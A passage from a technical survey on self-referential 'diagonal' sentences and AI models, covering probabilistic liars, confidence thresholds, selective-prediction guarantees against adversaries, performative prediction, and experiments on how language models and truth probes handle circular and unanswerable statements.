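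Bowen replies that the agent should have an indeterminate attitude to such a sentence. A collection of sets represents this attitude, and, as in supervaluation, each set is one acceptable way of making it precise. If some of the sets are entirely below 0.5 and others are not, it is indeterminate whether Z₁ is true. The agent still lacks a stable precise attitude, but it no longer fails to take into account a fact about its set.

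The next sentence mentions this indeterminacy:

Z₂: Either every probability in the agent's set for Z₂ is less than 0.5, or it is indeterminate whether this is so.

If it is indeterminate whether the whole set is below 0.5, the second half of Z₂ holds. The agent should then be certain of Z₂, but then its set would contain only 1, and Z₂ would be false. Bowen responds by applying the same solution one level up, so that it is indeterminate whether the agent's attitude is indeterminate. Another sentence can refer to that status, which requires a third level, and so on. Bowen accepts the whole series, with a new revenge problem and a new reply at each step.

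The series resembles Field's "determinately" operators and raises the same question about what all its levels have in common. Bowen does not think the same attitude is right for every case of indeterminacy, so suspended judgement can be right for Z and an indeterminate attitude right for Z₁. This makes the theory more complicated, but it seems consistent.

The reply is harder to apply to a program. If M prints a range of probabilities, anyone can read it, so it is clear which range M gave. Suppose M prints "0 to 1" in response to "M's range for this sentence is entirely below 0.5". The sentence is false. M has not made a false claim, because its range includes 0, but the range gives the user no information about the sentence, and the answer "true or false" had the same drawback.

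### From a probability to a verdict

Users often need a verdict, which is commonly obtained from a probability by setting a confidence threshold. Suppose M answers "true" if its probability is at least 0.9, answers "false" if it is at most 0.1, and declines otherwise. M handles Z well, because a probability near 0.5 makes it decline. But D, "M does not answer 'true' to this sentence", now amounts to "M's probability for this sentence is less than 0.9", which is a probabilistic liar with M's own cut-off as its threshold.

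| M's probability for D | M's response | D is | M's response is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | "true" | false | wrong |
| 0.90 | "true" | false | wrong |
| 0.89 | declines | true | not wrong |
| 0.05 | "false" | true | wrong |

Suppose M takes its probabilities from a logical inductor and each day receives a new version of D about that day's answer. By the paradox resistance theorem, the probability M assigns to D converges to 0.9, the threshold at which M switches from declining to answering "true". On days when the probability is slightly below 0.9, M declines and D is true, and on days when it is 0.9 or slightly above, M answers "true" and is wrong.

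Garrabrant and colleagues' results imply that the share of true sentences keeps returning to about 0.9, and so the share of false answers to about 0.1. The probabilities can be well calibrated over all the days even though every "true" that M prints is wrong. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 makes these errors rarer but does not remove them, because the probability then converges on 0.99.

The assignment of 2013 gives D a probability of exactly 0.9, so the outcome depends on whether 0.9 counts as confident enough. If M answers "true" only when the probability is above 0.9, it declines to answer and makes no error. But a program usually has only approximations and, as in the dosing problem, cannot always tell whether two numbers are equal.

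A sharp cut-off also causes trouble when a logical inductor relies on its own future probabilities. If it will later give a sentence a probability of at least 0.5, it can't always infer that the sentence is at least 50% likely. The inference fails for "My later probability for this sentence will be less than 0.5", which is certainly false if the later probability is at least 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the condition "at least 0.5" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 near the threshold. They remark that with a sharp condition the result would be both undesirable and false.

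M could make its cut-off gradual too. Suppose its chance of answering "true" rises linearly from 0 at a probability of 0.85 to 1 at a probability of 0.95, and it otherwise declines to answer. The chance that D is true then varies continuously with M's probability for D, and the two are equal at about 0.864. There, M declines about 86.4% of the time, which makes D true, and answers "true" the other 13.6% of the time. M's probability is exactly right before it makes the random choice. But whenever M answers "true", its answer is wrong, so it can avoid the error only if its chance of answering "true" to D is zero.

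## Do the guarantees of selective prediction cover self-referential questions?

Selective prediction is the machine learning theory of models that may decline to answer. It offers rules for when to decline, and proofs that some of these rules keep errors rare even when an adversary with unlimited computing power picks the questions. The adversary could pick a diagonal sentence, and whether the proofs cover that case depends on what they assume about the correct answers.

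### Chow's rule

The theory began in the 1950s with C. K. Chow's work on character-recognition machines that may reject a character instead of guessing. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting. Suppose the question is whether a sentence is true, and let p be the probability that it is. A wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a right answer carries no loss, and declining carries a loss of c.

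- Answering "true" costs 1 − p on average.
- Answering "false" costs p on average.
- Declining costs c.

The choice with the lowest expected loss is "true" if p is above 1 − c, "false" if p is below c, and declining if p is in between. If c is 0.2, the model declines whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, declining never has a lower expected loss than the better answer, because one of the two answers always has an expected loss of 0.5 or less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the model does not need to know p exactly. When c is 0.2, knowing that p is above 0.8 is enough to choose "true".

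Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose that raising c from 0.20 to 0.21 makes the model answer 1,000 more questions. It was between 79% and 80% sure of each of these answers, so we can expect 200 to 210 of them to be wrong. Adding up such steps gives the total number of errors without anyone checking an answer. Both the calculation and Chow's rule require accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

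### Charging for wrong answers

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests of language models should state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive exactly when q is above t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

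| Probability of being right | Expected score for answering | Score for declining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds. The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives 3. It also offers an equivalent scale that is easier to explain to a test-taker, with 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer.

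This is Chow's rule in another form. If we subtract each score from 1 and multiply the result by 1 − t, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 − t for declining and 1 for a wrong answer. A threshold of 0.75 therefore corresponds to c = 0.25.

Under this scoring, M should decline the diagonal sentence D, "M does not answer 'true' to this sentence", because either definite answer is certain to be wrong and would score −3. But Chow's rule, in the form given above, uses a single probability p and takes 1 − p as the chance that "false" would be right. That is correct only if the sentence has the same truth value whichever answer M gives.

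| Sentence | Chance that "true" is right if M gives it | Chance that "false" is right if M gives it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence with p = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| M does not answer "true" to this sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M answers "true" to this sentence | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A single probability fails for D as it did for the probabilistic liar Z, because M can predict its own answer, and that prediction is a reason to change p. M would instead have to estimate the chance that "true" would be right if it gave that answer, estimate the same for "false", and decline if neither chance was above t. The scoring rule can stay the same because it already refers to the chance that the answer given is right.

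The error calculation fails in the same way. If M answers "true" to 1,000 diagonal sentences with a probability of 0.9 for each, the calculation predicts 100 errors, but all 1,000 answers are wrong. Tests of whether a model follows a stated threshold t also assume that its probabilities do not depend on t. Under this assumption, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* counts a model as inconsistent if it declines a question at one threshold and answers it at a higher one. The assumption fails if M takes its probabilities from a logical inductor, whose probability for D tracks t.

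### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

A confidence threshold allows some errors. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied a stricter goal called perfect selective classification, in which the model may never be wrong about a question it answers. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes their strategy, in which the model keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only if they all give the same answer.

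Suppose a crane drops every load at or above some unknown weight, and each question has the form "The crane will drop this load of x tonnes". Each hypothesis is one possible value for the unknown weight. The crane has held loads of 2 and 4 tonnes and dropped loads of 7 and 9 tonnes, so the unknown weight must be above 4 tonnes and at most 7.

| Load | What the remaining hypotheses predict | Model's answer |
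|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | All predict that the crane holds it | "false" |
| 5 tonnes | They disagree | declines |
| 8 tonnes | All predict that the crane drops it | "true" |

No other error-free strategy can answer more questions. If two remaining hypotheses disagree about a load, either could be correct, so any definite answer could be wrong. The gap also shrinks as data come in. If the loads are spread evenly over a range, the gap takes up at most 2/(n + 1) of that range on average after n lifts. After 99 lifts, the model therefore declines to answer for at most 2% of new loads on average.

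The agreement rule works much worse for other classes of hypotheses. Suppose the crane's motor fails only within some unknown interval of temperatures, and has never failed so far. The interval might be tiny and contain any temperature that nobody has tried, so the hypotheses disagree about every new temperature and the model declines them all, even after a million successful lifts. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, warn that the rule can lead a model to decline every test question even when the test resembles the training data. *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data* (2023) avoids this by training one reasonably accurate classifier and then a selector that learns from the classifier's mistakes when to decline, but the answers are no longer certain to be right.

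The agreement rule also assumes that one of the hypotheses is correct. If none is, the goal can instead be for the model to match the best hypothesis in the class on every question it answers. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) calls a model that does this pointwise-competitive.

### When an adversary picks the questions

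An adversary who chooses the loads cannot make the agreement rule give a wrong answer, but can reduce its coverage to zero by asking only about loads between 4 and 7 tonnes. A useful guarantee must therefore limit the number of abstentions as well as errors.

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh set such a limit in 2008 in their "knows what it knows" framework. An adversary asks one question at a time, and the model either answers correctly or says "I don't know" and then learns the answer. With N hypotheses, a model using the agreement rule declines at most N − 1 times, because each answer it learns after declining rules out at least one hypothesis. With infinitely many hypotheses, there may be no limit. The adversary can keep asking about weights inside the crane's remaining gap, which never closes completely.

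In *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the model receives the whole test before it decides which questions to decline. It first trains an ordinary classifier on n labelled examples. An adversary then picks n test questions with full knowledge of the classifier, the algorithm and the correct answers. The adversary needs only one question that the classifier gets wrong, because it can repeat that question n times. The algorithm, Rejectron, defends against this by searching for a hypothesis that agrees with the classifier on the training data but disagrees with it on many test questions. It declines the questions on which the two disagree, then searches for another such hypothesis. A mistake repeated a thousand times is easy to detect, because one alternative hypothesis differs from the classifier on all thousand copies.

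The guarantee depends on how flexible the hypotheses are, as measured by their VC dimension d, the largest number of questions for which they include every possible combination of answers. For the crane, d is 1 because the hypotheses can give either answer about a single load, but none predicts that the crane will drop the lighter of two loads and hold the heavier. For a test drawn from any fixed distribution, the error rate on the test plus the rate at which the model would decline ordinary questions is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and n = 10,000, this is 1%. The share of test questions that the model declines has no such limit, and should not have one, because the adversary may have filled the whole test with questions unlike any in the training data.

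Kalai and Kanade instead count each declined question as a fixed loss c, as Chow did. Their algorithm chooses which questions to decline so as to minimise the worst possible loss over all hypotheses consistent with the training data. Its average loss is at most slightly higher than if it had declined exactly the questions the adversary replaced. If c is 0.1 and the adversary replaces 10% of the questions, the average loss is at most 0.01 plus a small term. With d = 1 and n = 10,000, that term is about 0.0035, and the guarantee holds with 99% probability.

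Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider a stream of T questions. Most may be ordinary questions drawn at random, but an adversary can insert any number of others, and the model is never told which are which. The model is penalised for wrong answers and for declining ordinary questions, but not for declining inserted ones.

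In the crane example, a model that knows how the ordinary questions are distributed can answer each load in the gap so that a wrong answer removes at least half of the ordinary loads from the gap. After 20 wrong answers, fewer than one ordinary load in a million falls inside the gap. The model then declines everything in the gap, which leads on average to at most one needless decline in a million questions. This holds however many loads the adversary inserts. For other classes, Goel and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty by how likely a random set of questions is to allow every combination of answers. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some inaccuracies in their arguments and extends the approach to thresholds with randomly wrong labels.

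If the distribution is unknown, the model cannot calculate how much of it lies inside the gap, and the guarantees become weaker. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) covers all classes with a finite VC dimension, as long as the adversary fixes the insertions in advance. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) also lets the adversary choose the labels, so the same question can have different answers at different times. Because there may then be no hypothesis that is always right, the guarantee compares the model's errors with those of the hypothesis that fits the labels best in hindsight.

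The table gives the main bounds without constant factors. In the last two rows, a is a number the designer chooses to trade errors against needless declines.

| Setting | What the adversary chooses | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| "Knows what it knows", N hypotheses | every question | no errors, at most N − 1 declines |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | all n test questions | error rate on the test plus rate of declining ordinary questions: √(d/n) |
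| Kalai and Kanade | a share s of n test questions | average loss: cs + (d log n)/n |
| Goel and colleagues, known distribution | inserted questions | errors plus needless declines: d² log T |
| Goel and colleagues, unknown distribution, d = 1 | inserted questions | errors plus needless declines: √(T log T) |
| *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* | inserted questions, in advance | errors: T^(3a); needless declines: d² (log T)^(5/3) T^(1−a), for a up to 1/3 |
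| Montasser | inserted questions and all labels | errors beyond those of the best hypothesis: √(T^(1+a)); needless declines: T^(1−a), both with further factors that depend on the class |

Over a million questions, Montasser's algorithm makes roughly 10,000 errors and 10,000 needless declines (T^(2/3)) when the labels are arbitrary, and roughly 1,000 of each (√T) when some hypothesis is always right. The second figure is close to the best possible, because for some classes with d = 1, every algorithm that does not know the distribution makes about √T errors or about √T needless declines.

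Declining has a drawback outside these models too. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove that enlarging the region in which a fixed classifier declines reduces its errors on inputs that an adversary has altered, but always means that it answers fewer unaltered ones.

### What the adversary may not choose

Apart from Montasser's, all the guarantees in the table assume that a single function determines the correct answer to every question, and that this function is among the hypotheses. The adversary can therefore choose the questions but not their correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues state that the function must stay the same between training and testing. Their example is detecting illegal images, where legality under US law depends only on the image itself, though they note that the function would change if the law did.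 Heinzler's "clean-label" adversary likewise cannot change the correct answers, and even the examples it inserts are correctly labelled.

These theorems also fix the function before training starts, but the truth value of D depends on the model that training produces. They therefore do not cover D, for the same reason that the theorem of Suzuki and colleagues on making hallucinations rare does not.

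The assumption is slightly weaker than it sounds when the model learns one answer at a time. If the distribution is known, Goel and colleagues can allow the adversary to choose the function as it goes along, provided that some hypothesis still fits all the answers so far. When a load is in the gap and the model predicts that the crane will drop it, this adversary may declare that the crane held it. But each contradiction narrows the gap, and once a load is outside the gap, the adversary has to accept the model's answer. D, however, contradicts M's definite answer every time, regardless of earlier answers.

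Montasser's adversary comes closest to asking diagonal questions, because its labels need not fit any hypothesis. It knows the algorithm and everything that has happened so far, but it has to choose each label before the model replies, and the reply is partly random. The algorithm uses brackets, each a pair of functions that encloses some of the hypotheses. For the crane, the bracket from 5 to 6 tonnes answers "false" below 5 tonnes and "true" from 6 tonnes up, and declines in between. The algorithm picks a bracket at random, gives that bracket's answer, and then reduces the weight of every bracket that was wrong.

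This algorithm would do badly if it received a diagonal sentence D repeatedly. It works in blocks, and before each new block it builds brackets that give a definite answer to every question from the earlier blocks. Once D has appeared in an earlier block, the algorithm therefore answers it every time and is always wrong. If it calls D true 50 times and false 50 times, it makes 100 errors. A hypothesis that always calls D true makes only 50, because D is true whenever the algorithm calls it false. The theorem would rule out such a large difference in the long run, but it does not apply because D gets its truth value after the algorithm replies.

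The comparison with the best hypothesis is also misleading for such questions. If the model had answered "false" 100 times, D would have been true every time, and a hypothesis that always labels D true would have made no errors. But if the model had followed that hypothesis, D would have been false all 100 times.

### Does the agreement rule decline diagonal sentences?

Soundness under the agreement rule depends on the same assumption, and the crane example shows how it can fail. Suppose M judges the sentence "The crane will drop this load" before each lift, and an engineer fits a stronger cable whenever M answers "true". If the load is too heavy for the ordinary cable, the sentence behaves like D. If M answers "true", the stronger cable holds and M is wrong. If M answers "false" or declines, the crane drops the load, so "false" is also wrong.

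M follows the agreement rule here, so it can change its answer to a question as it learns, unlike the fixed program of the earlier sections. Suppose the ordinary cable fails at 4.5 tonnes and the data are as before.

1. M gets a load of 5 tonnes. The hypotheses disagree, so it declines. The engineer does nothing, the crane drops the load, and M records the result.
2. M gets another load of 5 tonnes. Every remaining hypothesis now puts the limit at 5 tonnes or less, so M answers "true". The engineer fits the stronger cable, the crane holds the load, and M is wrong.
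3. M records that the crane held 5 tonnes. No single limit fits both records, so M has no hypotheses left. It can no longer use the rule even for a load of 1 tonne, although that load was never in doubt.

M was safe in step 1 only because it had not yet learned the answer. The same happens with D if M receives it every day and is then told whether it was true. On the first day M declines and is told that D was true. On the second day all its hypotheses classify D as true, so it answers "true" and is wrong. A model that is never given the correct answer to D will keep declining, but only if its hypotheses disagree about D at the start. If training on similar sentences about other models has already led them all to rate D as probably true, M answers "true" on the first day.

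Representing D as a question whose answer is "decline" would not solve the problem within this theory. Heinzler points out that declining is an output of the model and that no example has it as its label. In the terms used here, declining is an abstention, not an indeterminacy verdict.

The agreement rule does work if the hypotheses take M's reply into account. Each hypothesis then predicts what happens for a given load and reply, and M gives an answer only if every remaining hypothesis predicts that the answer will be right once M has given it. Suppose M has two hypotheses, one that its warnings change nothing and one that they prevent the drop. Before M has issued any warnings, the two disagree about whether "true" would be right for 8 tonnes, so M declines. They agree that "false" is right for 3 tonnes, so M still answers. For D, both definite answers are wrong under a hypothesis that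 describes the sentence correctly, so M declines however much data it has.

This rule is never wrong as long as the hypotheses include the true relation between replies and outcomes. To include it, they must allow for the possibility that a sentence is about M, and no filter can detect every such sentence. To be safe, M could allow for the possibility that any reply to any sentence makes itself false. But then some hypothesis would always predict that M's answer was wrong, so M would decline to answer every sentence.

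The engineer also cares about more than M's soundness. The answer "true" about the 5-tonne load was incorrect, but it prevented an accident, whereas declining to answer led to one. None of the scoring rules above gives credit for preventing the accident.

### Forecasters and outcomes that depend on forecasts

Statisticians met the same problem with probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. David Oakes proved in 1985 that no deterministic method of forecasting is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. A simple rule for the weather shows why:

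- If today's forecast is below 50%, it rains.
- If today's forecast is 50% or above, it stays dry.

Suppose it rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day. The forecaster is then badly calibrated whatever it predicts. The weather depends on the forecast in the same way that the truth of the probabilistic liar Z depends on an agent's probability for Z. If the forecasting method is deterministic, anyone who knows the method and the past weather can work out the whole sequence in advance, before any of the forecasts are issued.

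In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can become calibrated, with high probability, by choosing its forecasts partly at random. This holds against every rule that sets each day's weather without using that day's random choice. The rule may depend on the forecaster's method, the odds with which it chooses, and all earlier forecasts.

One method of this kind keeps a tally, for each forecast value, of how many more rainy days there have been than the forecasts implied. Suppose the tally is +3 for 40% and −1 for 50%. The forecaster then announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would move the tally further from zero if the forecast was 40% and closer to zero if it was 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. If we measure the damage by the squares of the tallies, these effects nearly cancel on average, so the expected damage is small whether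 or not it rains.

Randomness no longer helps if the rule can use the forecast that was actually chosen, because the rule can then always make that forecast wrong. D is such a case, since its truth depends on what M actually answers. The sentence "M is less than 50% likely to answer 'true' to this sentence" is easier to deal with because it is about M's odds. The table compares some ways of responding to this second sentence.

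| M's policy | The sentence is | Right | Wrong | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "true" | false | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always "false" | true | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| "true" 50%, "false" 50% | false | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| "true" 49%, declines 51% | true | 49% | 0% | 51% |

If M doesn't randomize, any definite answer it gives to this sentence is wrong. If it randomizes but never abstains, it can be right half the time, which averages −1 point when a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −3. M can answer "true" almost half the time and never be wrong if it combines randomness with abstention, but no such policy helps with D.

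Calibration is also a weaker requirement than correctness. A random forecaster can be calibrated against the rule above by announcing values close to 50%, which give very little information about whether it will rain on a given day.

Forecasts that affect outcomes are common. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced the term performative prediction for cases where using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use. Suppose an app forecasts the morning delay on a bridge. If it forecasts no delay, the actual delay is 30 minutes, and each minute in the forecast deters enough drivers to cut the actual delay by half a minute. A forecast of 20 minutes is stable, because the delay is then 30 − 10 = 20 minutes. If the developers start with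 a forecast of 0 and keep replacing it with the last observed delay, the forecasts are 0, 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved.

A yes-or-no verdict may have no stable value. Suppose the app must judge the sentence "The bridge will be congested this morning". If it answers "true", drivers stay away and the bridge is clear, but if it answers "false", they all take the bridge and it is congested. The drivers' response jumps from one extreme to the other, so the convergence proof does not apply, and retraining makes the app switch back and forth between the two answers.

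If the app may stay silent and loses 3 points for a wrong verdict, silence is the best policy, because it scores 0 instead of −3. But ordinary retraining will not keep the app silent. Suppose the bridge is congested every morning that the app makes no announcement. After a few weeks of such data, a retrained app will give congestion a probability close to 1, answer "true" and be wrong, as M was about the second 5-tonne load. To learn to stay silent, the app needs data on what happens after each kind of announcement, which it can collect only by making some announcements that turn out to be false.

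## How do language models handle self-referential and unanswerable questions?

In 1950 Alan Turing wrote that any definite answer a machine gives to "the appropriate critical question" must be wrong. *The Turing Deception* (2022) put this remark to ChatGPT, which replied that it was "not always the case". ChatGPT was mistaken, because a question is critical in Turing's sense only if every definite answer to it is wrong. This mistake about the theory of such questions doesn't show what a language model does when it is asked one and may decline to answer.

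Few experiments address this question directly. Most of the evidence comes from related tests, which use material such as circular statements that don't mention the model or factual questions the model cannot answer.

### Circular statements that have a solution

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested whether language models mistake circular statements for contradictory ones. In the following example, three people talk only about one another:

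- Ann: Bob's statement is true.
- Bob: Cal's statement is false.
- Cal: Ann's statement is false and Bob's is true.

If Bob's statement is false, then Cal's is true. But Cal states that Bob's is true, which is a contradiction. Bob's statement must therefore be true, which makes Ann's true and Cal's false, and this fits everything they say. Kripke's construction never finds this solution because each statement can get a truth value only after another has one, so all three remain gaps.

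Bae used 56 systems like this one, with four to six statements each and exactly one consistent assignment of truth values. For each system, Bae made a "grounded twin" by replacing enough references with the constants TRUE and FALSE to break every circle without changing any truth values. In the example, Cal could say "FALSE and TRUE" instead. That is false, so Bob's statement is true, and then so is Ann's. A second twin expressed the same conditions as logical constraints that did not mention truth.

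The models could answer TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED (for a statement that could be either true or false, like the truth-teller) or INCONSISTENT (for a system with no consistent assignment of truth values, like the liar). Answering INCONSISTENT is close to calling a statement indeterminate, but it is wrong for all 56 systems, since each has a consistent assignment.

| Version of the system | Correct answers | Rate of INCONSISTENT answers |
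|---|---|---|
| Circular | 32% | highest |
| Grounded twin | 72% | 31.0 percentage points lower |
| Constraint twin | 18% | 36.4 percentage points lower |

Difficulty does not explain the false INCONSISTENT verdicts, because the constraint twins were even harder for the models, yet the most common mistake there was UNDERDETERMINED. Unfamiliar wording does not explain them either, because all four models gave the circular prompts a higher probability per token than the grounded twins. The effect was about as large when Bae replaced the statements with registers that were on or off, so it does not depend on the word "true". It ranged from 57 points for Gemma-2-9B to 12 for Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, and the Llama-3.2-11B result could be due to chance.

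Bae also wrote 64 items in everyday language. Qwen3-VL-8B called every liar sentence among them INCONSISTENT and classified every grounded one correctly, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only these two kinds. But it also answered INCONSISTENT for every ungrounded sentence that can only be false. "This sentence is true and this sentence is false" would be an example. Bae points out that such sentences resemble ordinary contradictions, which may explain part of the error.

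In the main experiment, the models answered INCONSISTENT for 64% of the real paradoxes and for 43% of the circular systems that had at least one consistent assignment. A benchmark containing only paradoxes would therefore overstate how well the models recognise them.

These four models are weak by the standards of late 2026. A system of six statements has only 64 possible truth assignments, and a model that reasons at length can check them all, so the strongest current models may rarely make this mistake. The status of Bae's systems also does not depend on the model's answer. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush et al., 2024), an older collection of sentences that refer to their own phrases, shares this property. Bae notes that models find these sentences hard too, although their truth values are not circular.

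### A probe that has to judge its own score

Some researchers look for a model's truth judgements in its internal states instead of its answers. As a language model processes a sentence, it represents the sentence as long lists of numbers, called vectors. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses these vectors to estimate whether the sentence is true.

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma built a truth probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B. Subtracting the average vector for false sentences from the average for true ones gives a direction, and the probe converts a sentence's position along it into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as TRUE. After training on 120 sentences, the probe correctly classified 94% of 36 new ones. It made mistakes only on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

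Jansma then gave the probe sentences like this one:

The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE.

This is a diagonal sentence for the probe. Jansma describes the scores for such sentences as "all over the place" but does not list them. The probe worked on "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone did not cause the scattered scores.

The diagonal argument shows that the probe must be wrong about the paradoxical sentence, but not that its scores will be erratic. A probe that gave every such sentence a score of 0.99 would be wrong just as often. The scores may be erratic simply because the probe was trained on ordinary sentences, and these are about probes. A test would be to score "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to TRUE", for which either verdict is correct. If the scores for this sentence are just as erratic, the paradox is not the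 reason.

The sentence is diagonal only for the probe, so Qwen itself could classify it correctly if someone showed it the score. Jansma calls the experiment a toy example, and it is best read as an illustration of the theorem.

Bae used similar probes, fitted to 128 arithmetic statements. For the grounded twins, the probes could partly distinguish systems whose correct answer was TRUE from those whose correct answer was FALSE. They did no better than chance for the circular systems, but the same was true for the constraint twins, which rarely led the models to answer INCONSISTENT. Failing to find the truth value is therefore not enough to produce that false verdict. The probes read the models' states before the models had written out any reasoning, so the models may have worked out some of the values later.

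### Reading "neither" from internal states

A probe with only two categories must assign every sentence to one of them. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes with a third category on 16 open models. They used three sets of statements, about city locations, the uses of medicines and word meanings. The statements labelled "neither" contain invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

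One method trains three classifiers, one each to separate true, false and "neither" statements from the rest, and combines them into one probability for each category. It examines every word instead of only the last one, because the word that settles whether a statement is true may come earlier. It can also return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, so a set with two labels signals uncertainty.

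Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the models encode a third signal, distinct from those for true and false. Ordinary two-way probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. The signals for true and false were also not exact opposites, so a weak "true" signal is not the same as a "false" signal.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the third signal, "neither", by the model's knowledge, so it doesn't necessarily mark a truth-value gap. A statement is "neither" if what the model has learned gives too little support both to the statement and to its negation. Their example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, although a model that had never encountered Bissau would have no support either way. A statement about an invented city is closer to van Fraassen's Pegasus example, where the subject doesn't exist and so the statement has no truth value.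 Since "neither" would cover both statements, it justifies abstaining but is weak grounds for calling a statement indeterminate.

Paradoxes need not produce this signal. A model's training data includes a lot of discussion of the liar sentence, so the model does not lack information about it. The model may also have plenty of support for D, if it can predict that it will decline.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of statements that are neither true nor false. Unfamiliar ones contained invented names, and familiar ones came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled one kind as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of its judgements changed. Relabelling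 the unfamiliar statements changed up to 40% of the judgements, compared with at most 8.2% for the familiar ones.

The models' internal states were the same throughout, so these figures measure how firmly the states fix a boundary between true and not true, not whether a model changed its judgement of 40% of the statements. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters more than the form of a statement. Neither study included paradoxes. The liar sentence is as familiar as Bikini Bottom, but a newly written diagonal sentence is not, so results for one may not apply to the other.

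### Does a model know that a sentence is about itself?

A model can see why it should decline D only if it recognises that D is about its own answer. It does not need to predict that answer, because both definite answers are wrong. Some other sentences, such as "You will decline the next question", do require the model to predict its own behaviour.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a basic form of self-recognition in 25 open models. Markers in a conversation show whether each message came from the user, the system's instructions or the model. The researchers placed the same text in each of these positions and asked the model who had written it. Only seven models recognised their own messages. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" (meaning the model) with a probability of 0.77 when the text was marked as its own, and at most 0.07 when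 it was marked as coming from the user or the system.

In 13 models, including all seven that passed, internal states differed between the model's own messages and other messages. Li and colleagues edited these states in six of the seven. When they removed the difference, the models stopped claiming their own messages as theirs. When they added it to the states for a user's message, the models claimed that message more often. The ability to recognise their own messages had no clear relation to the models' scores on a test of graduate-level science.

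This matters when a later question is about an earlier answer, as with D₂, the sentence about Monday's answer. A model that mistakes its own earlier message for someone else's might get such a question wrong. But a model could understand "you" in a sentence without being able to recognise its own messages.

Predicting one's own answers is also hard. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models three things about their own behaviour:

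- whether a given word would appear in their list of associations with another word
- whether they would answer a request or refuse it
- which of four questions they would find harder

Researchers then compared the models' predictions with the same models' behavior in separate sessions. The best model, o4-mini, scored 73% overall, against the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models on ordinary benchmarks at the time, scored 50%. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a narrower task, in which a model must predict the first, second or third word of its own answer to a question.

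In both studies, the prediction and the behaviour come from separate runs, so a wrong prediction is an ordinary mistake that a better model could avoid. D combines them in a single run, because the model's answer is the behaviour the sentence describes.

To find out whether a model would decline a diagonal sentence like D, we have to give it one rather than rely on its own prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that, across nine evaluations, models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly described AI assistants in general. Phrasing the question in the first person made the answers more favourable but no more specific to the model.

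### How often do models decline?

Researchers have much more data on ordinary questions that a model should decline. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Some are mathematics problems with everything deleted except the final question.

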